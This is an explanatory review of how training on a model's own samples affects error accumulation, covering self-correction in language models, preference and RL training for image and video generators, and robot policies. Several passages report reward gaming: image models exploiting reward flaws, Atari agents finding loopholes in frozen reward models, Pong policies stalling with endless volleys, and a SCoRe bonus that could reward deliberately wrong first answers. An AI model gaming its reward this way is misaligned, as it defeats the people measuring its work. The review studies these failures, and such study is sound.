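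$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

The proof counts runs that contain a mistake rather than individual mistaken steps. The learner and expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whether we measure it on the expert's runs or the learner's. Training on $n$ complete demonstrations makes that chance small however long they are, provided that the same network acts at every step, as it does in a language model.

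Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, because it takes the error rate per step as given. In the example above, doubling the task to 200 steps at an error rate of 1% raised the number of spoiled steps from 37 to 114. But demonstrations that are twice as long also contain twice as many examples. If the error rate falls to 0.5% as a result, the number of spoiled steps only doubles, to 74.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no online method can improve on the SFT loss for every possible set of policies. But human writing does not meet all of the conditions. People respond to the same prompt in many ways, and for an expert who acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Online imitation has the same problem in the worst case. Language models also can't reproduce their human writers exactly, and this mismatch can add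 error that grows with length.

Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task where online practice helps enormously. The expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first action is easy to correct in the second step. An offline learner has to master the difficult first step, which takes a lot of data. An online learner can get the first step wrong, see where it ends up and learn the easy correction. The task is artificial, but proofreading has a similar structure if spotting and fixing a mistake is easier than avoiding it.

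Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the task got longer. In the one language task, closing brackets in the right order, it did get worse with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences require a more complex policy. Much real writing probably also requires a more complex policy as it gets longer, so the theory is less reassuring about long documents than its formula suggests.

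### Recovering without deleting anything

The usual argument for having a learner practice with its own mistakes assumes that it can recover from them, as a driver who has drifted to one side can steer back. Swamy and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a language model can only add tokens, so the argument doesn't obviously apply unless the model has some way to backtrack.

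A model can in effect backtrack by writing a correction after an error. Whether this repairs the damage depends on how people use or score the text. If only the final answer to a calculation counts, a model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "no, that should be 56" wastes only a few tokens, so $u$ in DAgger's bound is small. In a two-sentence summary, the reader still sees the false statement and a correction looks odd, so the best the model can do is avoid building on the error.

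Ordinary text probably contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, because people tend to remove their mistakes before publishing. A model may therefore need training to write such corrections.

### Exposure bias in DPO

DPO can teach this only to a limited extent from offline data, because its loss evaluates each response along the recorded text. The term $\Delta_\theta(y)$ in the loss is a sum over tokens:

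$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the recorded response up to token $t$. So the loss adjusts what the model would write after somebody else's first 50 tokens, even if the model would never write those 50 tokens itself.

Suppose a recorded response opens with ten tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. None of them is surprising, but the model would write that exact opening only about once in 1,000 attempts. What the model learns from DPO about the eleventh token therefore applies directly to a state it rarely reaches. It may also affect what the model does after similar openings, but the loss doesn't ensure this. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between how often a model reaches a useful state and how likely it is to choose a good token there.

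Unlike SFT data, preference pairs contain mistakes, mostly in the rejected responses. But the label covers the whole response, so DPO also lowers the probability of any sensible steps that follow the mistake. A pair gives the model a good recovery to learn from only if the chosen response contains a mistake and then corrects it. When responses are sampled from the current policy, that mistake is more likely to be the kind the model actually makes.

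A fixed set of a model's own samples stops matching the policy as training changes it. *ExPO* (2025) trained models on hard reasoning problems with DPO, using explanations the model had written itself as the chosen responses. Fixed explanations worked at first, but as training continued, they became less and less like what the current policy would write. Regenerating them during training kept them close to the policy.

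*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds exposure bias less critical than earlier work suggested. The experiment mixed rejected responses from the model being trained into UltraFeedback, in varying proportions and at different levels of quality. However, it added the model's own samples only as rejected responses, which show the model its mistakes but not how to continue after them, so the result has little bearing on recovery.

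### Why copying corrections failed

The most detailed study of recovery in text is Google DeepMind's *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave a model two attempts at each problem. After the first, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to rewrite the solution. They used the same instruction whether the first attempt was right or wrong, so the model had to judge that for itself. A program checked the answers during training, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference training.

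In one example, the model had to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8 = 192$ but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, because the two leave the same remainder, and got the right answer, 3.

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt than on its first. It solved 52.6% of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

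Kumar and colleagues first tried two methods of supervised training on corrections. STaR collects the model's own two-attempt transcripts, keeps those in which a wrong answer becomes right, and trains on them, in three rounds. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong solution from the model with a separate correct solution to the same problem. The table compares both with their eventual method, SCoRe. All figures are percentages of the test problems.

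| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus examples right both times | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples right both times | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

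STaR trained the model only on transcripts in which the first answer was wrong, so the model kept changing right answers too. Adding transcripts in which both answers were right made it do this less often, but also made it less likely to change wrong answers. With the same addition, the model trained with Pair-SFT no longer changed any wrong answers to right ones or any right answers to wrong ones.

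One cause was what Kumar and colleagues call *behavior collapse*, in which the trained models made few or no edits to their first attempts. The other was a mismatch between the mistakes in the data and the mistakes the model made later. During training, the Pair-SFT model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, even on problems it had not trained on, but it got worse at correcting its own new first attempts. The mistakes in the data came from the same model before training, so in this case the model's own samples became outdated within a single training run.

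### How SCoRe trains recovery

Sampling from the current policy fixes the mismatch but does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, the model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by solving the problem at once and repeating its answer. Ordinary training led to the second strategy.

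SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) has two stages designed to prevent this. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. Since the first attempt can barely change, the model has to improve the second.

In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus:

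$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is ideally larger than 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs a point.

By this arithmetic, the model could earn the most reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The results show no sign of that, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

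On MATH, SCoRe's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Kumar and colleagues' headline gain of 15.6 points in self-correction is measured against the original model, whose second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. Most of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. But SCoRe had fewer wrong first attempts to fix, and the proportion it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Its gain between attempts was 2.6 points larger than Pair-SFT's, a difference of only 13 problems out of 500, so the exact size of that lead shouldn't be given much weight.

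Removing SCoRe's first stage reduced the gain in accuracy between the first and second attempts to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. When the model trained on single attempts only, its first answers were slightly more accurate than SCoRe's, at 61.8%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the second attempt. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage gave a gain of 2.2 points and lower accuracy than SCoRe on both attempts.

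A second attempt might help simply because it is another try. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had the model produce 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent attempts and by 10.5 points when 16 were revisions of the other 16, so the revisions made use of the earlier attempts.

### Whose mistakes, and whose corrections?

Kumar and colleagues tested the same training methods on two kinds of programming mistake. In one benchmark, the model revised faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. In the other, HumanEval, it revised its own. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed the tests, and the base model was Gemini 1.0 Pro.

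| Training | PaLM 2's faulty programs, after repair | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired PaLM 2's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe, but it made its own programs worse when it revised them. The SCoRe model's revisions improved its own programs by 12.2 points. Most of the improvement over the original model came from fixing more errors, which was not the case on MATH. Kumar and colleagues conclude that self-correction requires on-policy sampling.

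The result shows that a model can be good at repairing another model's mistakes without being good at repairing its own. But the difference may also arise because all of PaLM 2's programs were faulty, so changing them was always right, whereas the model had to decide whether its own programs needed changing. Pair-SFT may have taught repair without teaching when to attempt it. The two methods also differ in their loss and rewards. And since neither trained on PaLM 2's mistakes, the comparison can't settle whether such training would have been enough. Testing that would take two runs of SCoRe with the same rewards, one using the model's own first attempts and the other using those of a different model of similar accuracy.

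In DAgger, an expert supplied all the corrections, which suggests that at least the corrections can come from outside the model. A model that learns to check its work by imitating a stronger model's reasoning may not even need to see its own mistakes.

The mistakes don't always have to be recent. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues saved the original model's first attempts and had the current policy write second attempts from them during reinforcement learning. This helped substantially, especially when training data were limited. Pair-SFT also used the original model's mistakes but paired them with fixed corrections, whereas in SCoRe the policy wrote its own correction each time and the checker scored whether it worked.

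## Do image generators show the same pattern?

Image generators also work in steps, so they can reach states that their training data never included. An *autoregressive* image model works much like a language model. A separate network converts small pieces of a picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the model generates these tokens one at a time, and the network turns them back into a picture. DPO and GRPO need no changes because the model gives every token a probability. A *diffusion* model starts from random noise and cleans up the whole picture a little at a time, so preference training needs some adapting.

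### DPO against GRPO in an autoregressive model

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, trained the autoregressive model Janus-Pro with offline DPO or GRPO. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of long, detailed scene descriptions. For DPO, Janus-Pro generated four images per prompt before training, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a preference pair. For GRPO, the current policy kept generating new groups of four during training, and the same reward model scored them. The two methods took about the same computing time.

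Tong and colleagues tested the results on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts all begin with "a photo of". Two of their reward models, HPS and ImageReward, predict which images people prefer. UnifiedReward and the fine-tuned ORM are multimodal language models that evaluate images, and the last row uses T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools as the reward. The final column gives results without training, when the reward model is used only to pick the best of four images.

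| Reward model | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 | – |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 | 82.14 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 | 82.41 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 | 84.49 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – | – |
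| Benchmark's own tools | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 | – |

On the familiar kind of prompt, DPO scored higher than GRPO with every reward model, by 5 points on average. On GenEval it scored lower with every reward model, by an average of 1.25 points, and with HPS or ImageReward it did slightly worse than the untrained model. Some individual GenEval skills changed more than the overall scores. With HPS, DPO raised the score for giving each object the right color from 63.5 to 70.3, but lowered counting from 54.4 to 48.1 and positioning from 76.3 to 67.3. GRPO improved counting and positioning and left color about the same.

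Tong and colleagues call their DPO off-policy, but it trains on a fixed set of images that Janus-Pro itself generated. The study therefore varies the loss and whether the samples are regenerated during training, but doesn't test training on another model's images. It also doesn't compare the trained models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. DPO may have moved the model further from that starting point, which could raise scores on familiar prompts and lower them on unfamiliar ones regardless of where the samples came from.

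The choice of reward model mattered more for DPO, whose GenEval scores varied by 2.7 points, than for GRPO, whose scores varied by 1.8. Both methods scored highest with UnifiedReward, which was also the best at picking from four images. Even picking with HPS, the weakest at this task, gave a score of 82.14, higher than any trained model in the study. The reward models could evidently judge images for the short prompts, but neither method passed all of that ability on to the policy.

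Further experiments with HPS come closer to testing freshness. In each additional round of DPO, the updated policy generated new images for the reward model to score, then became the new reference model. GRPO, which already used fresh images, also got a new reference model each round. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote extra prompts to triple the training set.

| Training with HPS | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
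|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| One more round | 55.07 | 50.71 | 77.63 | 79.35 |
| Two more rounds | 55.19 | 51.30 | 78.16 | 78.79 |
| Three more rounds | 55.28 | 51.45 | 77.45 | 78.21 |
| Triple the prompts | 54.30 | 51.11 | 79.25 | 78.21 |

Refreshing the pairs helped DPO a little on T2I-CompBench, but on GenEval it at best brought DPO back to the untrained model's level, so stale samples don't seem to be the main reason for its poor GenEval results. More varied prompts helped more. With three times as many prompts, DPO beat GRPO on both benchmarks without refreshed pairs. GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar prompts is uncertain, because the tables give no error bars and many of the GenEval differences are about one point.

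### Exposure bias in diffusion

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network takes $x_t$ as input and learns to estimate $\epsilon$. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it estimates, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. In training its input is always a real image with noise added, but in use its input is the result of its own previous step, which is the same mismatch as in text.

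In *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023) measured how fast errors add up by adding noise to real images and having a diffusion model remove it. A perfect model would recover the distribution of real images from any starting point. They measured the model's error with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). FID was 0.98 after 100 denoising steps, 2.59 after 500 and 3.54 after 1,000.

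Their remedy adds extra random noise to the network's input during training but leaves the target unchanged, so the network learns to tolerate slightly wrong inputs. FID after 1,000 steps fell to 2.74. As with the random tokens in Bengio's captioning experiment, the noise helped even though it didn't consist of the model's own errors.

A follow-up, *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023), reduced the problem without retraining. It traced the problem to the error in each of the network's estimates. Even if one step starts from a perfect input, that error makes the next input noisier than those the network saw for that step in training, and the excess accumulates. Scaling down the network's noise estimates during generation brings its inputs closer to those in training and improves the images. Part of the damage from exposure bias in diffusion is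 therefore regular enough for a simple correction to offset.

### Training on the model's own video

Errors have more time to accumulate in video, where many models condition each frame on the ones they have already generated. The standard training method, *teacher forcing*, gives the model real earlier frames. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate the earlier frames itself during training.

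The usual denoising loss needs a correct continuation, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that none is available for video the model generated itself. Scheduled sampling has the same problem in text. Self Forcing instead trains the model so that its generated videos, taken as a whole, match the distribution learned by a pretrained video model. It generates video in real time on a single graphics processor, and *Self Forcing* reports quality at least as good as that of much slower models. Nvidia adopted the method for a driving simulator, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), to stop errors from compounding over long drives.

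The later paper *Rolling Forcing* reports that errors still accumulate severely once a video runs longer than those in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that colors still shift and images still blur after the mismatch is gone, so exposure bias can't be the only cause.

*PhysStream* (2026) compared the methods at equal compute, starting from the same model. Teacher forcing scored best on five of eight measures, and on one measure of visual consistency it scored 81.7 to Self Forcing's 75.4. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Self Forcing, which had to generate each frame in only four denoising steps and received less information about the motion it should produce. All this evidence is indirect, because none of these methods trains on preferences.

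### Adapting DPO and GRPO to diffusion

DPO needs the probability of a finished output, which a diffusion model can't readily supply, because countless denoising paths lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, replaces this probability with the accuracy of the network's noise estimates. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) outlines the derivation, which swaps the loss over whole paths for an upper bound that takes one step at a time. Let

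$$g_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

be the amount by which training has reduced the error on a noisy version of image $x$. The loss for a pair is then $-\ln\sigma\big(c\,[g_\theta(x_w) - g_\theta(x_l)]\big)$, where $c$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose the reference model's squared error is 0.50 on both images. If training changes it to 0.48 on the chosen image and 0.53 on the rejected one, the difference in brackets is 0.05. The difference is also 0.05 if both errors rise to 0.52 and 0.57 respectively, so Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness as DPO in text.

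Diffusion-DPO trains on noisy images made by adding noise to finished ones. Even when the model generated the finished image itself, these noisy versions aren't the states it passed through while generating it. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a related method, D3PO, instead uses noisy images from the model's own denoising path.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Each denoising step counts as an action, and the reward comes once the picture is finished. A flow-matching model normally turns the same initial noise into the same picture every time, but GRPO needs varied pictures and a probability for each action. Flow-GRPO therefore adds randomness to each step and adjusts the rest of the step to keep the overall distribution of images the same. To save time, the model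 uses only 10 denoising steps during training and the normal 40 afterwards. The training images look worse, but this did no harm, because GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way and raised its GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%. On object types left out of training, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. They report no offline results on these unfamiliar cases, so the gains don't show that training on fresh samples generalizes better than training on fixed ones.

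### Head-to-head tests in diffusion

The cleanest test of freshness in image generation is in an appendix to *Flow-GRPO*. Liu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO, using the same reward to pick the best and worst image from each group. The offline version drew all its images from the starting model, while the online version updated the generator every 40 steps. Online DPO scored higher on PickScore, a reward model for human preference, and the two did similarly on GenEval's tasks, though the paper gives these results only as curves. Flow-GRPO beat both versions by a wide margin. In Lanchantin's text experiments, online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so the loss seems to matter more in these image experiments.

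Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report numbers in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, but their comparison is less controlled. They trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 either on Pick-a-Pic, a fixed dataset of human choices between images, or on images it generated during training. For the online version, five automatic scorers ranked eight images per prompt, and the best and worst were used as a preference pair. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each scorer rated the trained model's images above the original model's. "Imitation" means SFT on the preferred images alone.

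| Training | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline imitation | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 |
| Online imitation | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Offline DPO | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every measure, by 3 to 19 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the images and the current policy. But they used the same scorers to pick the online pairs and to evaluate the results, while humans had labelled the offline pairs. That difference alone could produce much of the gap. The lead was only 4 points on PickScore, which was trained on human choices like those in the offline data.

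With imitation, the order reversed. The model drew the online images in only 10 steps, so they were poor, and copying even the best of them helped little. DPO could still learn from the difference between a poor image and a worse one. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) also learns from contrast, using expert images as good examples and the current policy's images as bad ones, and reports better results than earlier methods.

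Several newer methods keep the images fresh but relax other parts of Flow-GRPO. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one of them, DiffusionNFT, which adds noise to finished images, as Diffusion-DPO does, instead of following the model's own denoising path. In tests reported in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), it scored 0.96 on GenEval, against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Fresh finished images may therefore be enough, even if the noisy states in between are artificial. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also trains on older samples, using importance sampling to correct for their age. Online training has spread to commercial systems, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports numerous GRPO variants among them within a single year.

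### Sameness and reward exploitation

Training for high scores can reduce variety. Without a KL penalty, Liu's model trained on PickScore converged on a single style and drew nearly the same picture from different initial noise. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented this. *Distribution-Based Regularization* still measured a large loss of variety in the same base model after training for GenEval. A score for how much the images differ fell from 0.405 to 0.224 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.151 with DiffusionNFT. A second set of measurements showed smaller drops, from 0.372 to 0.274 and 0.204 respectively. The strength of the penalty may explain some of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues.

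Image models also learn to exploit flaws in the reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the usual signs late in training, when the reward keeps rising but images develop artifacts and oversaturated colors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic, artifact-heavy images with many kinds of reward. In Liu's experiments, the model reached 95% on GenEval with or without the KL penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer. *GARDO* (2025) penalizes only images whose reward is uncertain and gives extra credit for variety.

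None of these measurements includes an offline method trained on the same reward, so they can't show that fresh samples cause the damage. Training on fixed samples can also lower scores. When Tong and colleagues picked each DPO pair from 16 images instead of 4, the GenEval score fell from 77.31 to 75.30, a drop they attribute to bias from excessive selection.

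## Do robots show the same pattern?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied preference training to simulated robots and Atari games before the method became standard for chatbots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. A reward model learned from these choices while reinforcement learning trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The two processes ran together, so people kept comparing clips of the policy's latest behavior. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In a separate test, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

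Christiano and colleagues tested whether the comparisons had to be recent by collecting all of them at the start of training, using an automatic judge that knew the true reward instead of human raters. The reward model still scored the policy's newest behavior, but it had learned only from early clips, and performance was poor. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy gets into different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward.

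A reward model from a successful run can still mislead a new policy. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual game score collapsed. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, the judge could mark down a new trick soon after it appeared.

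In both studies, the policy kept generating new samples, but the reward model judging them got no new comparisons. Ibarz's agents also reused older samples. Fresh samples are therefore not enough if the judge can't evaluate them. Tang's judge also stayed fixed, and online training still did better, but Tang's policy could already write competently at the start. It probably didn't have to move as far from the judge's training data as a game-playing policy that starts by acting at random.

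### Imitation and PPO in simulation

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA, an openly available example, is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each component of a movement, it outputs a token that represents one of 256 intervals in that component's range. Each action moves the robot's arm, and the next camera image shows the result.

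In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA in simulation to pick up an object and put it on a plate. One version imitated demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Adding demonstrations stopped helping at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that many as the baseline. The other version learned by PPO, earning 0.1 points for grasping and holding the right object and 1 point for placing it correctly. These are task rewards, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference training.

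PPO's success rate on unseen objects and tables was 42.6% higher than the baseline's. Liu and colleagues also ran 15 tests that each changed something about the task. The table shows the average result for each type of change. The last two columns show each method's success rate divided by its rate under training conditions.

| Conditions | Imitation, % success | PPO, % success | Imitation, share kept | PPO, share kept |
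|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Visual changes: new tables, textures, image noise | 64.2 | 76.6 | 82% | 82% |
| New objects, containers or wording | 54.0 | 72.8 | 69% | 78% |
| New positions, or the object moves mid-task | 39.8 | 78.3 | 51% | 83% |

PPO succeeded more often in every group, but visual changes reduced both methods' success rates by the same proportion, which is why Liu and colleagues call the two comparable on vision. PPO had a moderate advantage with new objects and wording, and a large one when positions changed. In the hardest of these tests, the simulator moved the object shortly after the attempt began, and PPO succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for imitation.

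Recordings of individual attempts suggest why. When a grasp failed or the object moved, the PPO model tried again, while the imitating model carried on as if it were holding the object. The imitating model also kept trying to grasp one unfamiliar object that it already held. Liu and colleagues think the demonstrations contained no such situations. During training, PPO had also moved the arm through a wider area and more orientations than the planner had. This fits the theory of compounding errors.

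This is a hard test for imitation, though, because the planner's demonstrations showed no recoveries. Using 64,000 of them would teach no more about recovering than 16,000 did. People controlling a robot by hand make mistakes and correct them, so their demonstrations might have taught some recovery. A fairer comparison would also include DAgger, with the planner as the expert. Liu and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks and did not use a real robot.

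### Why PPO beat GRPO and DPO

Liu and colleagues also trained OpenVLA with GRPO and DPO. PPO did better than both, with two random seeds per method. GRPO, like PPO, trains on the current policy's samples, so training on such samples wasn't enough to get the best result. Several variants of GRPO did no better, including one in which all attempts in a group started from the same position.

Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because every action changes the situation for the next one. PPO's value model lets it credit a good grasp even if the robot later drops the object, whereas GRPO can only compare an attempt's reward with those of other attempts. The result differs from Lanchantin's text experiments, where online DPO and GRPO performed similarly.

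The DPO result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained on an offline dataset of whole attempts and derived the preferences from the same task reward. With so few points to earn, many attempts get identical scores, leaving little basis for preferring one over another. They name this and the mismatch between the dataset and what the policy does in use as likely causes of DPO's weakness, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

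### Adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated Liu's experiment and found that the imitation baseline could have been stronger. Their imitation model trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early, yet it succeeded in 62% of the changed conditions, against about 55% for Liu's. PPO still reached 77%.

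They then tested three ways of combining demonstrations with PPO. The first started PPO from the imitating model. The second added an imitation loss on the demonstrations during PPO training. The third penalized the policy's KL divergence from the imitating model, measured in states the policy itself reached. The added loss and the penalty both faded to zero early in training. All figures are percentages of successful attempts, and steps refer to practice in the simulator.

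| Training | Steps | As in training | Visual changes | New objects or wording | New positions | Average of changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| PPO, started from the imitating model | 1 million | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 | 69 |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
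| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 | 77 |

With the stronger imitation baseline, PPO's advantage under visual changes almost disappears, but it still leads by 36 points with new positions. Liu's overall gap is therefore smaller, but most of it still comes from new positions.

The KL penalty let PPO reach the same average with half the practice. It works somewhat like DAgger, with the imitating model as the expert, because it gives the policy a target in states the policy reached itself. Unlike a real expert, the imitating model is unreliable in unfamiliar positions, which may be why fading out the penalty worked slightly better than keeping it. Simply starting PPO from the imitating model left it weak on new positions. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that closely fits the demonstrations is harder to change with reinforcement learning.

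They trained most settings only twice and some only once. A weak KL penalty also gave an average of 52%, worse than PPO with no penalty, which looks odd. The halving of practice time is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

A similar mixture has worked on a real robot. Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026) first trained models to imitate both real and simulated demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation while continuing to train on the real demonstrations, so that the policy would not drift from what works on the real arm. Across four tabletop tasks, OpenVLA's real-world success rate rose from 40.0% with imitation alone to 64.0%. A newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, rose from 45.9% to 66.1%. They evaluated only one trained model per condition, so the margins are rough, but both models improved on every task.

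Without simulated demonstrations to start from, the policy was still nearly useless after more than three million steps of practice, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen successes that almost never happen. On one task, a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded only 6.3% of the time on the real robot. These mixtures also learned from task rewards.

### Learning from a real robot's own attempts

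Running millions of steps on a physical robot is slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. *VLAW* (2026) notes that researchers therefore test on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO mainly in simulation. Researchers working with real robots tend to collect a batch of attempts, retrain the policy and repeat.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, partly on its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and for some tasks an operator could take control to correct a mistake. A second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success, and the researchers used its predictions to mark each of the robot's own actions as good or bad. The policy then trained on all the data, including demonstrations and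 attempts by older versions, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input. When the trained policy was used, its input always included the positive text. This let the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them.

Training on the robots' own experience, including corrections, more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version of the model trained on demonstrations for the same task.

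Amin and colleagues used only autonomous attempts to train a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it folded 50% more items per hour. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up from a starting position in which it often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, raised its success rate to 97%. This shows that a robot can learn to avoid a mistake using only its own attempts and labels of whether they succeeded. Human corrections helped with large mistakes, but Amin and colleagues note that interrupting the robot is disruptive, and that even experts correct it inconsistently and don't improve subtle qualities such as speed.

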